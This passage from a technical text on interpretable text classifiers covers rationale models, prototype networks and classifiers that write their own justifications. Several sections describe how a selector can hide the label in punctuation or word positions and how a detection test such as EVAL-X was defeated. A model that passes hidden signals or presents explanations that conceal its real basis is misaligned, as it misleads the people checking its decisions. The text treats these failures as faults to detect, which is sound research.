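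### Labels hidden in the pattern of selection

Jacovi and Goldberg use the term Trojan explanation for any highlight that carries information in a way its readers would not expect. Besides using punctuation, a selector can encode the label in the position or number of the selected words, or in an arbitrary code such as the distance between dashes. It can also pass on evidence for every label but one, so that the predictor infers the remaining label from the missing evidence.

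Jacovi and Goldberg tested whether the pattern of selected words reveals the model's decision. They trained a separate network to guess the decision using only the mask of ones and zeros that marks which words were selected. On SST-2, a set of film-review sentences labelled positive or negative, the network was right 59.7 percent of the time for Lei and colleagues' model, 62.8 percent for HardKuma and 52.2 percent for FRESH. Random guessing would give 50 percent. On longer film reviews, it was right 69.1 percent of the time for Lei and colleagues' model.

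Another experiment gave a network only the rationale's length and its counts of capital letters and certain punctuation marks. On a four-way classification of news items, the network correctly predicted the decision of Lei and colleagues' model in 46.8 percent of cases, that of HardKuma in 47.7 percent and that of FRESH in 43.3 percent.

Jacovi and Goldberg point out that neither result proves that the predictor uses these signals. The results show that the information is available and that nothing in the design prevents the predictor from using it. The mask can also carry this information even if the selector hasn't learned to encode the label in it. A mask has one entry per word, so it reveals the text's length, and real evidence may tend to appear in different places for different labels.

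The same counts taken from the full news items give the punctuation experiment a better baseline than random guessing. They already predicted the decision in 41.4 percent of cases, far above the 25 percent expected by chance, so selection added only two to six percentage points. The mask experiment has no such baseline, so some of its 59.7 percent may also come from the texts themselves.

### When the selector decides first

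A rationale can mislead even if it contains no strange code. In the "Iran" example, the selector classifies a film review as negative because of the country's name, but passes on only the word "disappointed". Jacovi and Goldberg call this a dominant selector. The predictor gives the same label because of how the selector chooses words. Suppose "disappointed" appears in 100 reviews, of which 60 are negative. If the selector passes it on only from reviews it has already classified as negative, nearly every extract containing the word will be labelled negative. The word becomes a reliable sign of the label, as the full stop did, but a reader has no reason to suspect it.

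Jacovi and Goldberg give another invented example, a long review of a book holder with both praise and complaints. One selector highlights only "nice", while another highlights remarks from both sides, and both models return "positive". The first selector must have weighed the praise against the complaints, but its highlight doesn't show how. A user could not tell from the word "nice" whether the holder's sturdiness affected the decision. The fuller highlight seems to allow such a check, but its selector may also have determined the label before highlighting the remarks.

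Hsia and colleagues showed that EVAL-X, a test made to detect hidden labels, can easily miss this failure. EVAL-X trains an independent classifier on randomly masked texts with their true labels and then gives it the rationales. This classifier has not learned any code shared by a selector and predictor, so its accuracy should drop sharply if the rationales are only commas that encode the label. Hsia and colleagues defeated the test by taking a model's predicted label and highlighting the words in the review that were most typical of that label in the training data. These highlights played no part in the decision because they were computed from it.

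With ten such words, the EVAL-X classifier was right 83.7 percent of the time, compared with 92.5 percent for the original model. That drop was below the ten-point limit Hsia and colleagues used for a warning. With 100 words, the two were almost equally accurate. The test detected the method only when the highlights were very short, with accuracy of 61.5 percent for a single word. This kind of test can therefore expose an arbitrary code, but it may pass a selector that decides first and then picks words that support its decision.

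In *The Irrationality of Neural Rationale Models*, Zheng, Booth and colleagues (2021) build such a model step by step:

1. Train an ordinary classifier on full texts.
2. Have the selector keep the first word if that classifier predicts "positive" and the first two words if it predicts "negative".
3. Train the predictor to recover the label from the one or two words.

The result is about as accurate as the full-text classifier and just as hard to understand. To disguise it, they replace the second step with a rule that keeps the three most positive or most negative words, depending on the prediction, so the rationales look sensible. They then suggest training a single network to imitate the first two steps, so that the system would look like a standard selector and predictor. A flexible selector could learn the same behaviour without anyone planning it.

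FRESH has a similar structure, because it chooses the extract using scores from a classifier that has already learned to predict the label from the full text. Jain and colleagues claim only that the extract faithfully shows what the second classifier used, and they are right.

### Harmless edits and a guessing game

If a selector picks words for understandable reasons, small changes in wording should have little effect on its choices. Zheng and colleagues tested a HardKuma model and a model that used the score-function method on film-review sentences with five grades of sentiment. They replaced one noun, verb or adjective at a time with a word of similar meaning, such as "author" for "writer". They used BERT to find words that fitted the sentence and a dictionary database to confirm that the old and new words shared a meaning. People checked 100 edits and found that 91 preserved the sentiment,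 and that the original rationale was still adequate in all 91.

Zheng and colleagues counted only edits that left the model's prediction unchanged. The rationale still changed in 33.5 percent of these cases for HardKuma and 22.6 percent for the score-function model. Most of these changes involved one word. For the score-function model, 78 percent of them occurred at the edited word itself, which is a fairly mild instability. For HardKuma, more than 70 percent occurred at other words, often five or more places away.

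The HardKuma result may look worse than it is, because Zheng and colleagues treated any word with a value above zero as selected, so a shift from zero to a tiny fraction counted as a change. But changes far from the replaced word are harder to dismiss, because swapping in a synonym at one end of a sentence should not alter whether a distant word counts as evidence.

Graduate students with machine-learning knowledge then tried to predict the selectors' behaviour. After studying ten real decisions, they saw a sentence before and after an edit and had to match each version to its rationale. They succeeded in 45 of 80 cases. Guessing would give about 40 on average, and 45 or more about one time in six. The study was small, and the task was hard because the two rationales often differed by one word. Someone with a rough idea of what a selector tends to choose could still fail. The result still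 suggests that looking at a few examples is not enough to predict a selector's choices in detail.

### Penalising evidence left behind

Yu and colleagues' remedy for degeneration is a second predictor, which tries to recover the label from the words the selector drops. The selector then pays the penalty

max(L_selected − L_leftover + h, 0)

where L_selected is the ordinary predictor's loss, L_leftover is the second predictor's loss and h is a margin chosen by the developer. The penalty disappears only when the leftover words are worse than the rationale by at least that margin. A selector that passes on a full stop and leaves "pretty gross" behind will therefore do badly.

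The test used sentences about appearance from beer reviews, where the models kept eight words on average. The table shows accuracy using only the selected words and using only the remaining words. A classifier given the full text scored 87.1 percent, and one given no words scored 51.3 percent.

| Selector | Selected words | Leftover words |
|---|---|---|
| Random words | 74.3% | 83.1% |
| 2016 design | 81.4% | 74.6% |
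| 2016 design with penalty | 82.9% | 73.2% |
| Selector also given a predicted label | 87.0% | 85.8% |
| Same selector with penalty | 85.3% | 73.6% |

Giving the selector a predicted label raised accuracy almost to that of the full text, but the leftover words then predicted the label better than those left after random selection, which indicates degeneration. The penalty largely corrected this and lowered accuracy by less than two points. Adding the penalty to the 2016 design made little difference, and leftover accuracy of about 73 percent means that much of the evidence was still outside the rationale. People guessing the label from the leftover words were right 63.5 percent of the time for the 2016 design and 58.0 percent for the version with both the predicted label and the penalty.

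In their later comparison, Brinner and Zarrieß found that a second predictor raised comprehensiveness from 0.210 to 0.354 on film reviews and from 0.367 to 0.472 on biology abstracts. Accuracy, measured by F1, rose from 0.930 to 0.955 on the film reviews but fell from 0.753 to 0.703 on the abstracts.

The penalty cannot rule out a hidden code, even though Yu and colleagues prove that an ideal selection, one that is sufficient, comprehensive and compact, is an optimal solution to their training problem. Zheng and colleagues point out that a selector could pass on all the real evidence and still start the rationale with one or two words as a signal. The predictor could then use only the signal, while the other evidence would just make the rationale more convincing.

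### Sharing an encoder

Another remedy uses one encoder for both the selector and the predictor. This is meant to make a private code harder to learn, because features useful for choosing words must also be useful for predicting from them. In Liu and colleagues' comparison, sharing the encoder raised F1 against human highlights from 49.8 to 69.4 percent for beer aroma when the models kept about 20 percent of the text. At the same length, F1 for palate fell from 58.8 to 51.7 percent.

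Adding the attacker further improved the shared-encoder model in every text experiment, for example from 50.8 to 57.7 percent for appearance when a tenth of the words were selected. This suggests that sharing an encoder reduces the problem but does not remove it. Sharing an encoder also does not stop a dominant selector, which can use the same features as the predictor and still make the decision first.

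### Predicting before selecting

Jacovi and Goldberg propose a different order, which they call predict-select-verify. The predictor first classifies the full text. The selector then looks for a set of words that leads the same predictor to the same label, and the program verifies that it does. The selector cannot influence the label because it has already been chosen. Accuracy is the same as for a classifier with no explanations.

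This approach gives up the guarantee that unselected words had no effect. The highlight supports the decision, but other words may have mattered just as much. Many different highlights can pass the verification, including unhelpful ones such as "nice" for the book holder.

To find more useful highlights, Jacovi and Goldberg let the user ask why the model chose one label over another. The user marks words that seem to support the other label. If the predictor assigns that label to the marked words, a search finds the fewest added words that restore the original label. In one test, a model had labelled a business story about a fault in Siemens phones as science and technology. An automatic version of the search found that the model labelled the story correctly without its headline. Adding just "Siemens", "Cell" or "Users" from the headline restored the wrong label. A developer could use that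 result to look for headlines that mislead the model.

Brinner and Zarrieß's mask-optimisation method also starts with an ordinary classifier and its full-text prediction. For each text, it adjusts a mask until the kept words strongly indicate the label and the others do not. Each explanation requires hundreds of passes through the classifier, and the optimisation can drift towards strange inputs that happen to score highly. To limit this drift, the method adds noise and encourages neighbouring words to have similar mask values.

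Zheng and colleagues object that such designs depend on how the predictor responds to texts with missing words, and that this response may be arbitrary. Jacovi and Goldberg reduce this risk by also training the predictor on randomly highlighted texts. But the verification shows only how the predictor responds to the highlighted words alone, and the predictor may have used those words differently in the full text.

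### Can an opaque selector explain anything?

Zheng and colleagues argue that all these remedies leave the main problem unsolved, because nobody understands how the selector chooses. If users accept a rationale without knowing why the selector picked it, they might as well accept an ordinary classifier's label without a reason. They compare a rationale with the vector that an ordinary classifier computes just before its final layer. That vector also condenses the input and fully determines the output, yet nobody presents it as an explanation. They want a selector that people can understand, and they want it to collect evidence for every label impartially before any prediction is made.

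Jacovi and Goldberg agree that a selector with access to the labels during training can make hidden decisions. They think selection before prediction could work if the selector were a summariser that had never learned the classification task, but they know of no model that meets this condition. Zheng and colleagues do not offer an understandable selector either.

Zheng and colleagues' argument is strongest against the claim that a rationale explains the whole model. The predictor's guarantee still has some value, because a user knows which words the predictor received and can feed it other words to learn how it responds. The remedies also make some failures measurably less common, which matters if faithfulness is a question of degree. But a rationale omits words that affected only the selection, so their objection holds when someone uses a rationale to dispute a decision.

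### Checks to run, in order

A developer can test a rationale classifier in the following order, starting with faults that would make the later checks pointless.

1. Inspect the code to confirm that the predictor receives nothing from dropped words. The mask should contain exact zeros for them, and it should act before an encoder mixes information between words.
2. Train a new classifier on the leftover words, and another on what remains after random selections of the same length. If the first is as accurate as the second, the selector has probably left the real evidence behind.
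3. Try to predict the model's decision from the mask alone and from punctuation counts. Compare the results with those for random masks and full texts, since chance is too low a baseline.
4. Give the rationales to an independent classifier trained on randomly masked texts. A sharp drop in accuracy suggests a private code, but a small drop does not rule out a dominant selector.
5. Train an attacker against the finished predictor, and read the words that flip its labels. Full stops and other irrelevant words point to a false signal, while genuine praise in an unfavourable review does not.
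6. Change words outside the rationale, such as "Iran" to "Hawaii", and run both the selector and the predictor again. If the label changes, the original highlight left out something that affected the decision.
7. Replace single words with synonyms and count how often the rationale changes while the label stays the same. Record separately the changes that occur away from the edited word.
8. Report sufficiency and comprehensiveness alongside the scores for random words, and do not train the model to improve them.

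## Building and checking a classifier that predicts from similar training examples

An example-based classifier shows which training texts a new text resembles and derives the label from that resemblance. The design guarantees only this last step, from similarity to label. It gives no guarantee about which words mattered, because the encoder reads every word. A rationale classifier, by contrast, shows which words its predictor received.

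### Letting the training examples vote

In the simplest version, the developer trains an ordinary classifier, runs all the training texts through its encoder, and stores the vectors with their labels. For a new text, the program finds the k nearest stored vectors and returns their most common label. Papernot and McDaniel proposed this kind of vote using a network's internal vectors in 2018, and Wallace, Feng and Boyd-Graber applied it to text the same year.

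Suppose k is three, and the noodle review's nearest neighbours are the complaints about the queue and the inattentive staff, plus a favourable review of a ramen bar. The vote is two to one for "unfavourable", and each neighbour counts equally however close it is. Card, Zhang and Smith's classifier gives closer examples more weight:

p(c | x) = Σ w_i [y_i = c] / Σ w_i

Here y_i is the label of training example i, and the bracket equals 1 if that label is c and 0 otherwise. A typical weight is w_i = exp(−‖h − h_i‖²), where h and h_i are the vectors of the new text and the example. If the two complaints are at squared distances of 0.5 and 1.0 and the ramen review is at 2.0, the weights are 0.61, 0.37 and 0.14. Counting only these three examples, the probability of "unfavourable" is 88 percent. Training adjusts the encoder through this formula, so the vectors of texts with the same label move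 closer together.

Both methods keep the training data in the finished classifier, so correcting a neighbour's label can change the prediction immediately. But the encoder also learned from that neighbour, so removing it from the vote is not the same as training without it. Influence functions estimate the effect of training without it.

The predicted probability can also be high when a text barely resembles its nearest neighbours. If every squared distance in the example grew by 10, all the weights would shrink by the same factor and the probability would still be 88 percent. A simple vote has the same problem, since every text has three nearest neighbours, even a text in a language the encoder has never processed. Users therefore need to see the distances as well as the label.

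### Replacing the examples with prototypes

A large training set makes voting slow and gives people too many examples to inspect. Prototype networks instead compare the new text with a few learned vectors. *ProtoTEx* (Das, Gupta and colleagues, 2022) adapted this design from image classification. Its training data included about 14,900 sentences, but the model compares each new sentence with only 20 prototypes.

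The encoder first turns the sentence into a vector x. The program then measures the squared distance from x to each prototype p_j, and a linear layer combines the distances into a score for each class:

score(c) = Σ_j W_cj ‖x − p_j‖²

W_cj is a learned weight that links prototype j to class c, and a softmax turns the scores into probabilities. Das and colleagues left out the constant that such layers usually add, so a sentence's label depends only on its distances from the 20 prototypes.

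In the simplest case, there are two classes with one prototype each, and each class's score is minus the squared distance from the text to that class's prototype. Suppose the noodle review is at a squared distance of 0.5 from the complaint prototype and 2.0 from the praise prototype. The scores are then −0.5 and −2.0, which the softmax turns into probabilities of about 0.82 for "unfavourable" and 0.18 for "favourable".

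Training for accuracy alone could leave the prototypes far from any real text. ProtoTEx therefore adds two clustering terms to the usual classification loss, each with its own weight:

L₁ = (1/m) Σ_j min_i ‖p_j − x_i‖²

L₂ = (1/n) Σ_i min_j ‖x_i − p_j‖²

There are m prototypes and n training examples. The first term pulls each prototype towards its nearest example, and the second pulls each example towards its nearest prototype.

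To see why both L₁ and L₂ are necessary, suppose there are examples at 0 and 10 on a number line. With two prototypes at 0, L₁ is zero even though neither prototype represents the example at 10, but L₂ is 50. With prototypes at 0, 10 and 40, L₂ is zero even though the third prototype is far from any example, but L₁ is 300.

### A class defined by what is missing

ProtoTEx detects propaganda in news articles. Propaganda sentences have recognisable features, such as name-calling and exaggeration, but other sentences may have nothing in common except that they lack these features. Das and colleagues therefore use one negative prototype for all sentences without propaganda and the other 19 prototypes for propaganda.

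Training alternates between two phases. In one, the program moves the prototypes towards their nearest examples and changes nothing else. In the other, it adjusts the encoder and the linear layer to predict labels more accurately and to bring examples closer to their nearest prototypes. Each phase handles the two classes in turn and sets the distance between an example and the other class's prototypes to infinity, so the negative prototype never moves towards propaganda sentences.

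In the validation data, sentences without propaganda were nearest to the negative prototype, and propaganda sentences were nearest to the others. This separates the two classes cleanly but gives a weak explanation when the model finds no propaganda. If the program represents each prototype by its closest training sentence, it shows the same sentence as the main evidence for every one of these decisions. The user learns that the text looked ordinary, but not which kinds of propaganda the model came close to finding.

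### The propaganda results and later comparisons

The dataset had 21,230 sentences, of which 35 percent contained propaganda. In 2022, Das and colleagues measured macro-F1, the average of the F1 scores for the two classes, which gives the rarer class equal weight. ProtoTEx scored 0.75, the same as BART-large, the network it used as its encoder, so adding prototypes did not lower the score on this task. BERT-large scored 0.73, a nearest-neighbour vote on BART vectors 0.67 and random guessing 0.47.

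A simpler version without the negative prototype or the alternating phases scored 0.62. Because it lacked both, the comparison does not show how much each contributed.

ProtoTEx did less well in later tests. *ProtoSiTex* (Nareti, Kumar and colleagues, 2025) reports that ProtoTEx correctly classified 92.4 percent of film reviews and 75.3 percent of tweets sorted by emotion. RoBERTa-Large, a stronger relative of BERT, scored 96.3 and 83.2 percent without prototypes. The encoder may account for much of this gap, because a newer prototype network, ProtoSiTex, uses RoBERTa-Large as its encoder and scored 96.6 and 84.2 percent.

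### From whole texts to sentences and phrases

ProtoTEx turns each input into one vector. That is reasonable for a single news sentence, but a long review can mix praise and complaints, and a user may struggle to see why it resembles another long review. *Interpretable Text Classification Via Prototype Trajectory* (Hong, Baek and Wang, 2020) describes ProtoryNet, which compares one sentence at a time.

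The model's encoder produces a vector for each sentence, and the program finds the nearest prototype. It keeps the similarity to that prototype and sets the rest to zero. A recurrent network then reads the similarities in order and predicts the label. The user sees one prototype per sentence, with a sentiment score that the program gets by feeding the prototype to the model as if it were a complete review. If a review went from praising the food to complaining about the waiter, the explanation would show that change.

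On six sets of reviews, ProtoryNet was on average 1.9 percentage points less accurate than DistilBERT, a compact version of BERT. Hong and colleagues also tested a variant that kept the encoder fixed, which cut the number of trained parameters from more than 256 million to 68,000. They compared this variant with ProSeNet, which uses prototypes for whole texts. On restaurant and business reviews of at least 25 words, the variant was 94.9 percent accurate and ProSeNet 93.1 percent. On shorter reviews, the variant was 86.3 percent accurate and ProSeNet 94.3 percent. Sentence prototypes therefore seem to help mainly when a text has several sentences.

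ProtoryNet's last step is harder to follow than ProtoTEx's. Its recurrent network may give a late complaint more weight than early praise, but the user cannot see that rule in the list of prototypes. ProtoryNet also matches whole sentences to prototypes, which is too coarse for the noodle review because its praise and complaint are in the same sentence.

*Advancing Interpretability in Text Classification Through Prototype Learning* (Wei and Zhu, 2024) presents ProtoLens, a classifier that matches phrases to prototypes. A window slides across the text, and the encoder compares each short run of words with each prototype. For every prototype, a small network uses these similarities to estimate the position and length of the most relevant passage. The encoder processes that passage again, and a logistic regression adds up the resulting similarities, each multiplied by a learned weight. In one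 film review, the phrase "some great actors playing these characters" matched a prototype about good acting. The explanation therefore includes selected words as well as similar examples.

Wei and Zhu report that ProtoLens is more accurate than ProtoryNet on all five of their datasets, but their ProtoryNet figures match those of the variant with the fixed encoder. Compared with the fully trained version, ProtoLens would be more accurate on three datasets, equally accurate on one and less accurate on film reviews (90.3 percent versus 91.4 percent for ProtoryNet).

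ProtoSiTex splits sentences at punctuation marks such as commas, so it would separate "The noodles were superb" from the complaint that follows. It assigns each piece to its closest prototype and can give a text several labels. Nareti and colleagues tested it on 3,002 hotel reviews labelled with any of eight aspects of a stay. Its macro-F1 of 87.2 percent equalled RoBERTa-Large's. Six other prototype networks, including ProtoTEx, ProtoryNet and ProtoLens, had balanced accuracies between 38 and 50 percent. A classifier that returned the same labels for every review would score 50 percent, so these designs probably failed to adapt to multiple labels. The comparison is therefore weak evidence of their quality on other tasks.

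### How many prototypes, and how closely to tie them to real text

If a classifier has too few prototypes, unlike texts have to share one, but if it has too many, several may represent the same pattern and there will be more than anyone will read. Hong and colleagues started with 200. On product reviews, 92 of these were not the nearest prototype to any validation sentence, while one was nearest to more than 40 percent of sentences. After removing the rarely used prototypes and retraining the later layers, they needed 7 to 23, depending on the dataset, to keep the same accuracy. ProtoLens did best with 20 to 50 prototypes. In ProtoSiTex, adding prototypes improved accuracy at first, but too many led to redundancy.

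The developer must also decide how to link each prototype to text that people can read. ProtoTEx uses its clustering terms to keep prototypes near real examples and displays the closest ones. ProtoryNet moves each prototype onto the vector of its nearest training sentence every ten rounds of training. ProtoLens moves each prototype towards the average of three similar sentences. Linking prototypes to real text need not reduce accuracy. When Wei and Zhu removed this step from ProtoLens, its accuracy fell by between 0.8 and 1.9 points.

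All of these classifiers make their own predictions. *Learning to Explain* (Wei, Fazli and Zhu, 2025) instead trains a prototype network to copy a large language model's labels, which makes it a post-hoc method. The network matched the language model's label for 89.6 percent of texts on average. For the rest, its prototypes support a label that the language model did not give.

### Prototypes inside a language model

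Each time a language model predicts the next token, it solves a classification problem with about 50,000 classes. A final layer like ProtoTEx's would need a weight for every pair of token and prototype. With 16,384 prototypes, that is about 820 million weights, more than half the size of a model with 1.6 billion parameters.

PRISM avoids this cost. Ley, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Prototype Language Models*, keep the ordinary final layer and divide its input into parts:

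z = Σ a_i p_i + r

Wz = Σ a_i Wp_i + Wr

The vector z is the network's output at the current position, and W turns it into a score for every token. The number a_i is the cosine similarity between z and prototype p_i, which measures how closely their directions agree. PRISM keeps only the k highest similarities and never uses negative ones. The largest models have 32 active prototypes at a time. The residual r is the part of z that these prototypes do not reproduce.

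Each prototype has a fixed set of token scores, Wp_i, so a developer can list its highest-scoring tokens. In one example, a model trained on children's stories had to predict the next word in a sentence saying that a broken thing can be fixed "with a little". A prototype for set phrases raised the score of "bit", one for practical actions raised "help" and "work", and a third raised "love" and "care". Each candidate token's score is exactly the sum of the contributions from the prototypes and the residual.

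Clustering terms similar to ProtoTEx's keep the prototypes near real text. In the children's-story model, they raised the average similarity between a prototype and its nearest real position from 0.18 to 0.99, with almost no effect on prediction. This works best when the model is trained from scratch. Adding prototypes to an already trained model gave an average similarity of at most 0.47.

Ley and colleagues compared PRISM with ordinary models that had the same underlying network and 10 billion tokens of training text. The table gives each model's average accuracy on seven multiple-choice and yes-or-no tests and its perplexity, which is roughly the number of equally likely tokens the model is choosing between (lower is better).

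| Training text | Parameters | Accuracy, ordinary | Accuracy, PRISM | Perplexity, ordinary | Perplexity, PRISM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FineWeb-Edu | 124 million | 44.23% | 42.91% | 21.45 | 23.56 |
| FineWeb-Edu | 350 million | 46.20% | 44.88% | 17.83 | 20.22 |
| FineWeb-Edu | 760 million | 47.35% | 45.22% | 16.18 | 18.38 |
| FineWeb-Edu | 1.6 billion | 48.89% | 48.95% | 15.24 | 15.96 |
| Nemotron-CC | 1.6 billion | 49.67% | 47.32% | 15.50 | 17.90 |

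PRISM's average accuracy stayed within 2.5 points of the ordinary models', but this understates the loss, because several of the tests are so hard for models of this size that both kinds score close to chance. PRISM's perplexity was worse in every comparison. On Nemotron-CC, it needed 50 billion tokens to reach the accuracy that the ordinary model reached with 10 billion. But at the largest size, the prototypes added only 1.7 percent to the parameters and slowed training by only about 3 percent.

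### What the residual leaves unexplained

The two parts always add up to z because the residual contains everything the prototypes miss. PRISM would make the same predictions with random vectors in place of its trained prototypes, though the residual would be larger. The equation is therefore not evidence that the prototypes explain much, which depends on how small training has made the residual's effect. In ProtoTEx, the same replacement would generally change the predictions, because the final layer receives only the distances.

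Ley and colleagues measured this effect in the children's-story model with 16 active prototypes. Removing the residual raised the loss by 0.64, increasing perplexity from 3.5 to 6.6. Removing the prototypes raised perplexity to about 11,000, so the predictions depended mostly on the prototypes. Explanations with fewer prototypes were easier to read but left more of the prediction unexplained. Removing the residual raised perplexity to 9.1 with 8 active prototypes, but only to 4.2 with 64.

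These tests used simple stories and a model with 124 million parameters. For the larger models trained on web text, the main comparison gives the size of the residual but not how much predictions depend on it. Even a small residual can change which of two tokens with similar scores ranks first. A developer can check individual predictions by removing the residual and recording how often the top token changes. If it changes, the list of prototypes omits something that determined the prediction.

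Interventions provide some evidence that the prototypes have the effects their token lists suggest. Ley and colleagues used keywords to identify 86 prototypes related to sex and suppressed them while the model wrote. A separate language model rated the text on a scale from 0 to 2. The average rating for sexual content fell from 0.67 to 0.15, while writing quality stayed at about 1.0. Developers can therefore steer the model with these prototypes. But the program subtracted five times each prototype's contribution, although subtracting it once would have cancelled it, so the original text may not have depended on the prototypes as strongly as these ratings suggest.

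PRISM's prototypes also appear only at the output, after most of the network's computation. They show that a pattern such as "practical help" supported a token, but not how the earlier layers recognised that pattern. Ley and colleagues propose adding prototypes to those layers, which would make more of the computation visible, but this has not yet been tried.

### Similar in what respect?

All prototype classifiers have the same problem. A person can check the arithmetic that turns distances into a label, but the distances come from an opaque encoder.

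ProtoTEx correctly identified as propaganda a sentence about a scandal involving the American politician Al Franken that had "set off a feeding frenzy". The similar examples included a sentence about a "witch hunt", one about the FBI and one about a "Muslim spy ring". Das and colleagues, not ProtoTEx, highlighted the loaded phrases in these sentences. All of the sentences also concern investigations or suspicion in American politics, so the distances do not show whether the match came from the language or the subject.

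Comparing phrases narrows the possible reasons for a match but can still leave the reason unclear. In one unfavourable film review, ProtoLens selected "ended up watching it the whole 2 hours" as evidence. It matched this phrase to a prototype whose examples describe forcing oneself to keep watching and, in one case, giving up halfway. The match may reflect reluctance, or just the mention of how long someone watched. If it reflects only viewing time, the model could count a similar sentence from a delighted viewer as a complaint.

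A developer can distinguish between such explanations by editing the input. One edit could replace "set off a feeding frenzy" with "led to further inquiries", and another could put the original phrase into a sentence about football. The developer would measure the distance to the same prototype after each edit. If the distance depends on the wording, the first edit should increase it much more than the second. The developer would need many such pairs, because one edit may change the vector for unrelated reasons.

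Das and colleagues call their explanations faithful by design because the prototypes feed directly into the linear layer. That is true of the linear layer but not of the encoder. Nareti and colleagues more modestly call ProtoSiTex "semi-interpretable", since its encoder and attention remain opaque. Partial information may still be useful, as people who saw ProtoTEx's examples correctly predicted its output somewhat more often than people who saw random ones. But the examples are a poor basis for disputing a decision if nobody can tell which shared feature influenced it.

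### The example on display

ProtoTEx calculates with a prototype but shows the user the training example nearest that prototype. On a number line, suppose the prototype is at 0, the new text at 1 and the displayed example at −1. The text and the example are each at a squared distance of 1 from the prototype, but 4 from each other. A training example at 1.5 would be much closer to the text, at a squared distance of 0.25, but the program would not show it because it is farther from the prototype. Two texts can therefore be close to the same prototype for different reasons.

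A developer can check how much the differences between prototypes and their displayed examples affect predictions by replacing each prototype with its example's vector, rerunning the test data and counting the predicted labels that change. If few change, the examples are good substitutes for the prototypes. ProtoryNet makes this replacement during training, so its displayed sentences should match its prototypes closely if neither the prototypes nor the encoder change after the last replacement.

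Ley and colleagues treat a prototype as the centre of a cluster and retrieve several nearby contexts. A single example would not be enough, because each position in the training text has only one actual next token and a prototype has to represent a range of plausible ones. ProtoSiTex also collects several phrases for each prototype, and a separate language model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, summarises what they have in common. The summary is easier to read than the phrases, but it is post hoc because the classifier never uses it. A developer can test the summary by writing new phrases that fit it and checking whether the classifier places them near the prototype.

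The choice of prototypes to show can also mislead users. Das and colleagues rank prototypes by their distance from the new text, but the linear layer multiplies each distance by a weight. A nearby prototype with a small weight can therefore affect the label less than a more distant one with a large weight. To compare their effects, a developer can replace each distance in turn with its average over the training data and record how much the probability changes. The display is misleading if it omits the prototypes that produce the largest changes.

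### Redundant prototypes

Two ProtoTEx prototypes can end up in the same place despite the model's clustering terms. Das and colleagues checked for this overlap by finding the five training examples nearest to each of the 20 prototypes. With no overlap there would be 100 different examples, but they found only 17. After they normalised the distances, rescaling them to a common average and spread, the number of different examples rose to 88 and macro-F1 rose from 0.69 to 0.75.

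ProtoryNet and ProtoSiTex penalise prototypes for being too similar, but this can leave some of them unused. Hong and colleagues found that many of their prototypes were never used, and suspect that the penalty had pushed the spare ones away from all the sentences. Developers should therefore count unused prototypes as well as shared neighbours.

Redundant prototypes can also make the weights hard to interpret. Suppose two prototypes are almost identical, and for one class the linear layer gives the first a weight of −3 and the second a weight of 2. Together they act like one prototype with a weight of −1. Listed separately, the weights are accurate, but they look like strong evidence on opposite sides. A developer can fix this by merging the two prototypes, adding their weights and confirming that the predictions stay the same.

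## Building a classifier that writes its own justification

Rationales and training examples consist of text that already exists, so they can't supply a fact that the text leaves out. One multiple-choice question is "While eating a hamburger with friends, what are people trying to do?", with the options "have fun", "tasty" and "indigestion". A selector could highlight "with friends", but those words support "have fun" only if the reader knows that people usually enjoy eating together. A written justification can state the missing fact: "Usually a hamburger with friends indicates a good time."

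The same gap appears in natural language inference, the task of deciding whether one sentence, the hypothesis, follows from another, the premise ("entailment"), conflicts with it ("contradiction") or does neither ("neutral"). In one example, the premise describes a woman standing behind a laughing child on a swing, and the hypothesis says that a young mother is playing with her daughter. The correct label is "neutral". Highlighting "woman" and "mother" shows where the sentences differ, but doesn't explain that a woman near a child may not be her mother. In the noodle review, by contrast, the complaints are in the text, and a justification mainly has to relate them to the praise.

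### Two collections of human justifications

In *e-SNLI*, Camburu, Rocktäschel and colleagues (2018) collected justifications for an existing inference dataset of about 570,000 sentence pairs. More than 6,300 paid workers received pairs with the correct label, highlighted the words that mattered, and wrote an explanation that reused at least half of those words. The workers were asked for explanations that made sense on their own, such as "Anyone can knit, not just women" instead of "It cannot be inferred they are women".

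Some workers just put the premise and hypothesis into a template, such as "Just because [premise] doesn't mean [hypothesis]". Camburu and colleagues searched for these templates and had workers rewrite 11 percent of the explanations. They then graded a sample of 1,000 explanations and found an error rate of about 10 percent overall and 20 percent for entailment, where workers often gave only one of several necessary reasons.

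In *Explain Yourself! Leveraging Language Models for Commonsense Reasoning*, Rajani, McCann and colleagues (2019) used a similar procedure to build CoS-E, the source of the hamburger question. For each question, one worker received the correct answer, then highlighted words and wrote an explanation of at least four words. Version 1.0 has 7,610 training questions with three options each, and version 1.11 has 9,741 with five.

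The later version contains a lot of noise. For the question "What do you fill with ink to print?" and the answer "printer", the recorded explanation is "health complications". In *WT5?!*, Narang, Roberts and colleagues (2020) asked people to judge 100 human explanations from each dataset. Most raters agreed that the explanation supported the answer for 78 percent of the e-SNLI examples, but only 16 percent of the CoS-E examples.

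The workers knew the correct answer before they wrote their explanations, so they were justifying that answer rather than recording how anyone had reached it. A model trained to imitate these explanations also learns to justify a given answer.

### Explaining first, with two separate models

Camburu and colleagues built one classifier from two models. An explainer reads the sentence pair x and writes a justification z. A second model receives only z and outputs the label y:

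z ~ p(z | x), then y ~ p(y | z)

The symbol ~ means "drawn from". The design resembles a selector and predictor, but the explainer can use words that are not in the input. It can work on e-SNLI because a model given only the human-written explanations predicted the correct label 96.8 percent of the time. With generated explanations, accuracy was 81.7 percent, compared with 84.0 percent for an ordinary classifier built from similar networks.

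In this design, the justification can affect the label because the second model receives nothing else. But Kumar and Talukdar (2020), in *NILE*, argue that the explainer may still choose the label first. An explainer trained to justify the correct answer has to infer that answer before it can write the justification. Human explanations also take different forms for different labels, and "Child does not imply daughter", for example, has a form typical of neutral pairs. The second model could recognise the form and ignore the content, leaving the decision to the explainer, as with a dominant selector.

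Some justifications fit more than one label. "A woman is a person" explains both why "A woman is in the park" entails "A person is in the park" and why the same premise contradicts "There is no person in the park". A model that receives only the justification cannot determine which hypothesis the justification refers to.

Rajani and colleagues avoided this problem by giving the second model the question as well as the generated explanation. On version 1.0, validation accuracy rose from 63.8 to 72.6 percent. On the harder version 1.11, test accuracy was 55.7 percent, slightly below the 56.7 percent that the same classifier reached without explanations. The explanation can still affect the answer. When Rajani and colleagues rewrote the explanations for 50 questions to be misleading, accuracy fell from 60 to 30 percent. But it does not always determine the answer, since many of the classifier's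 errors on version 1.11 occurred even though the explanation contained the correct answer.

### Writing the label and justification together

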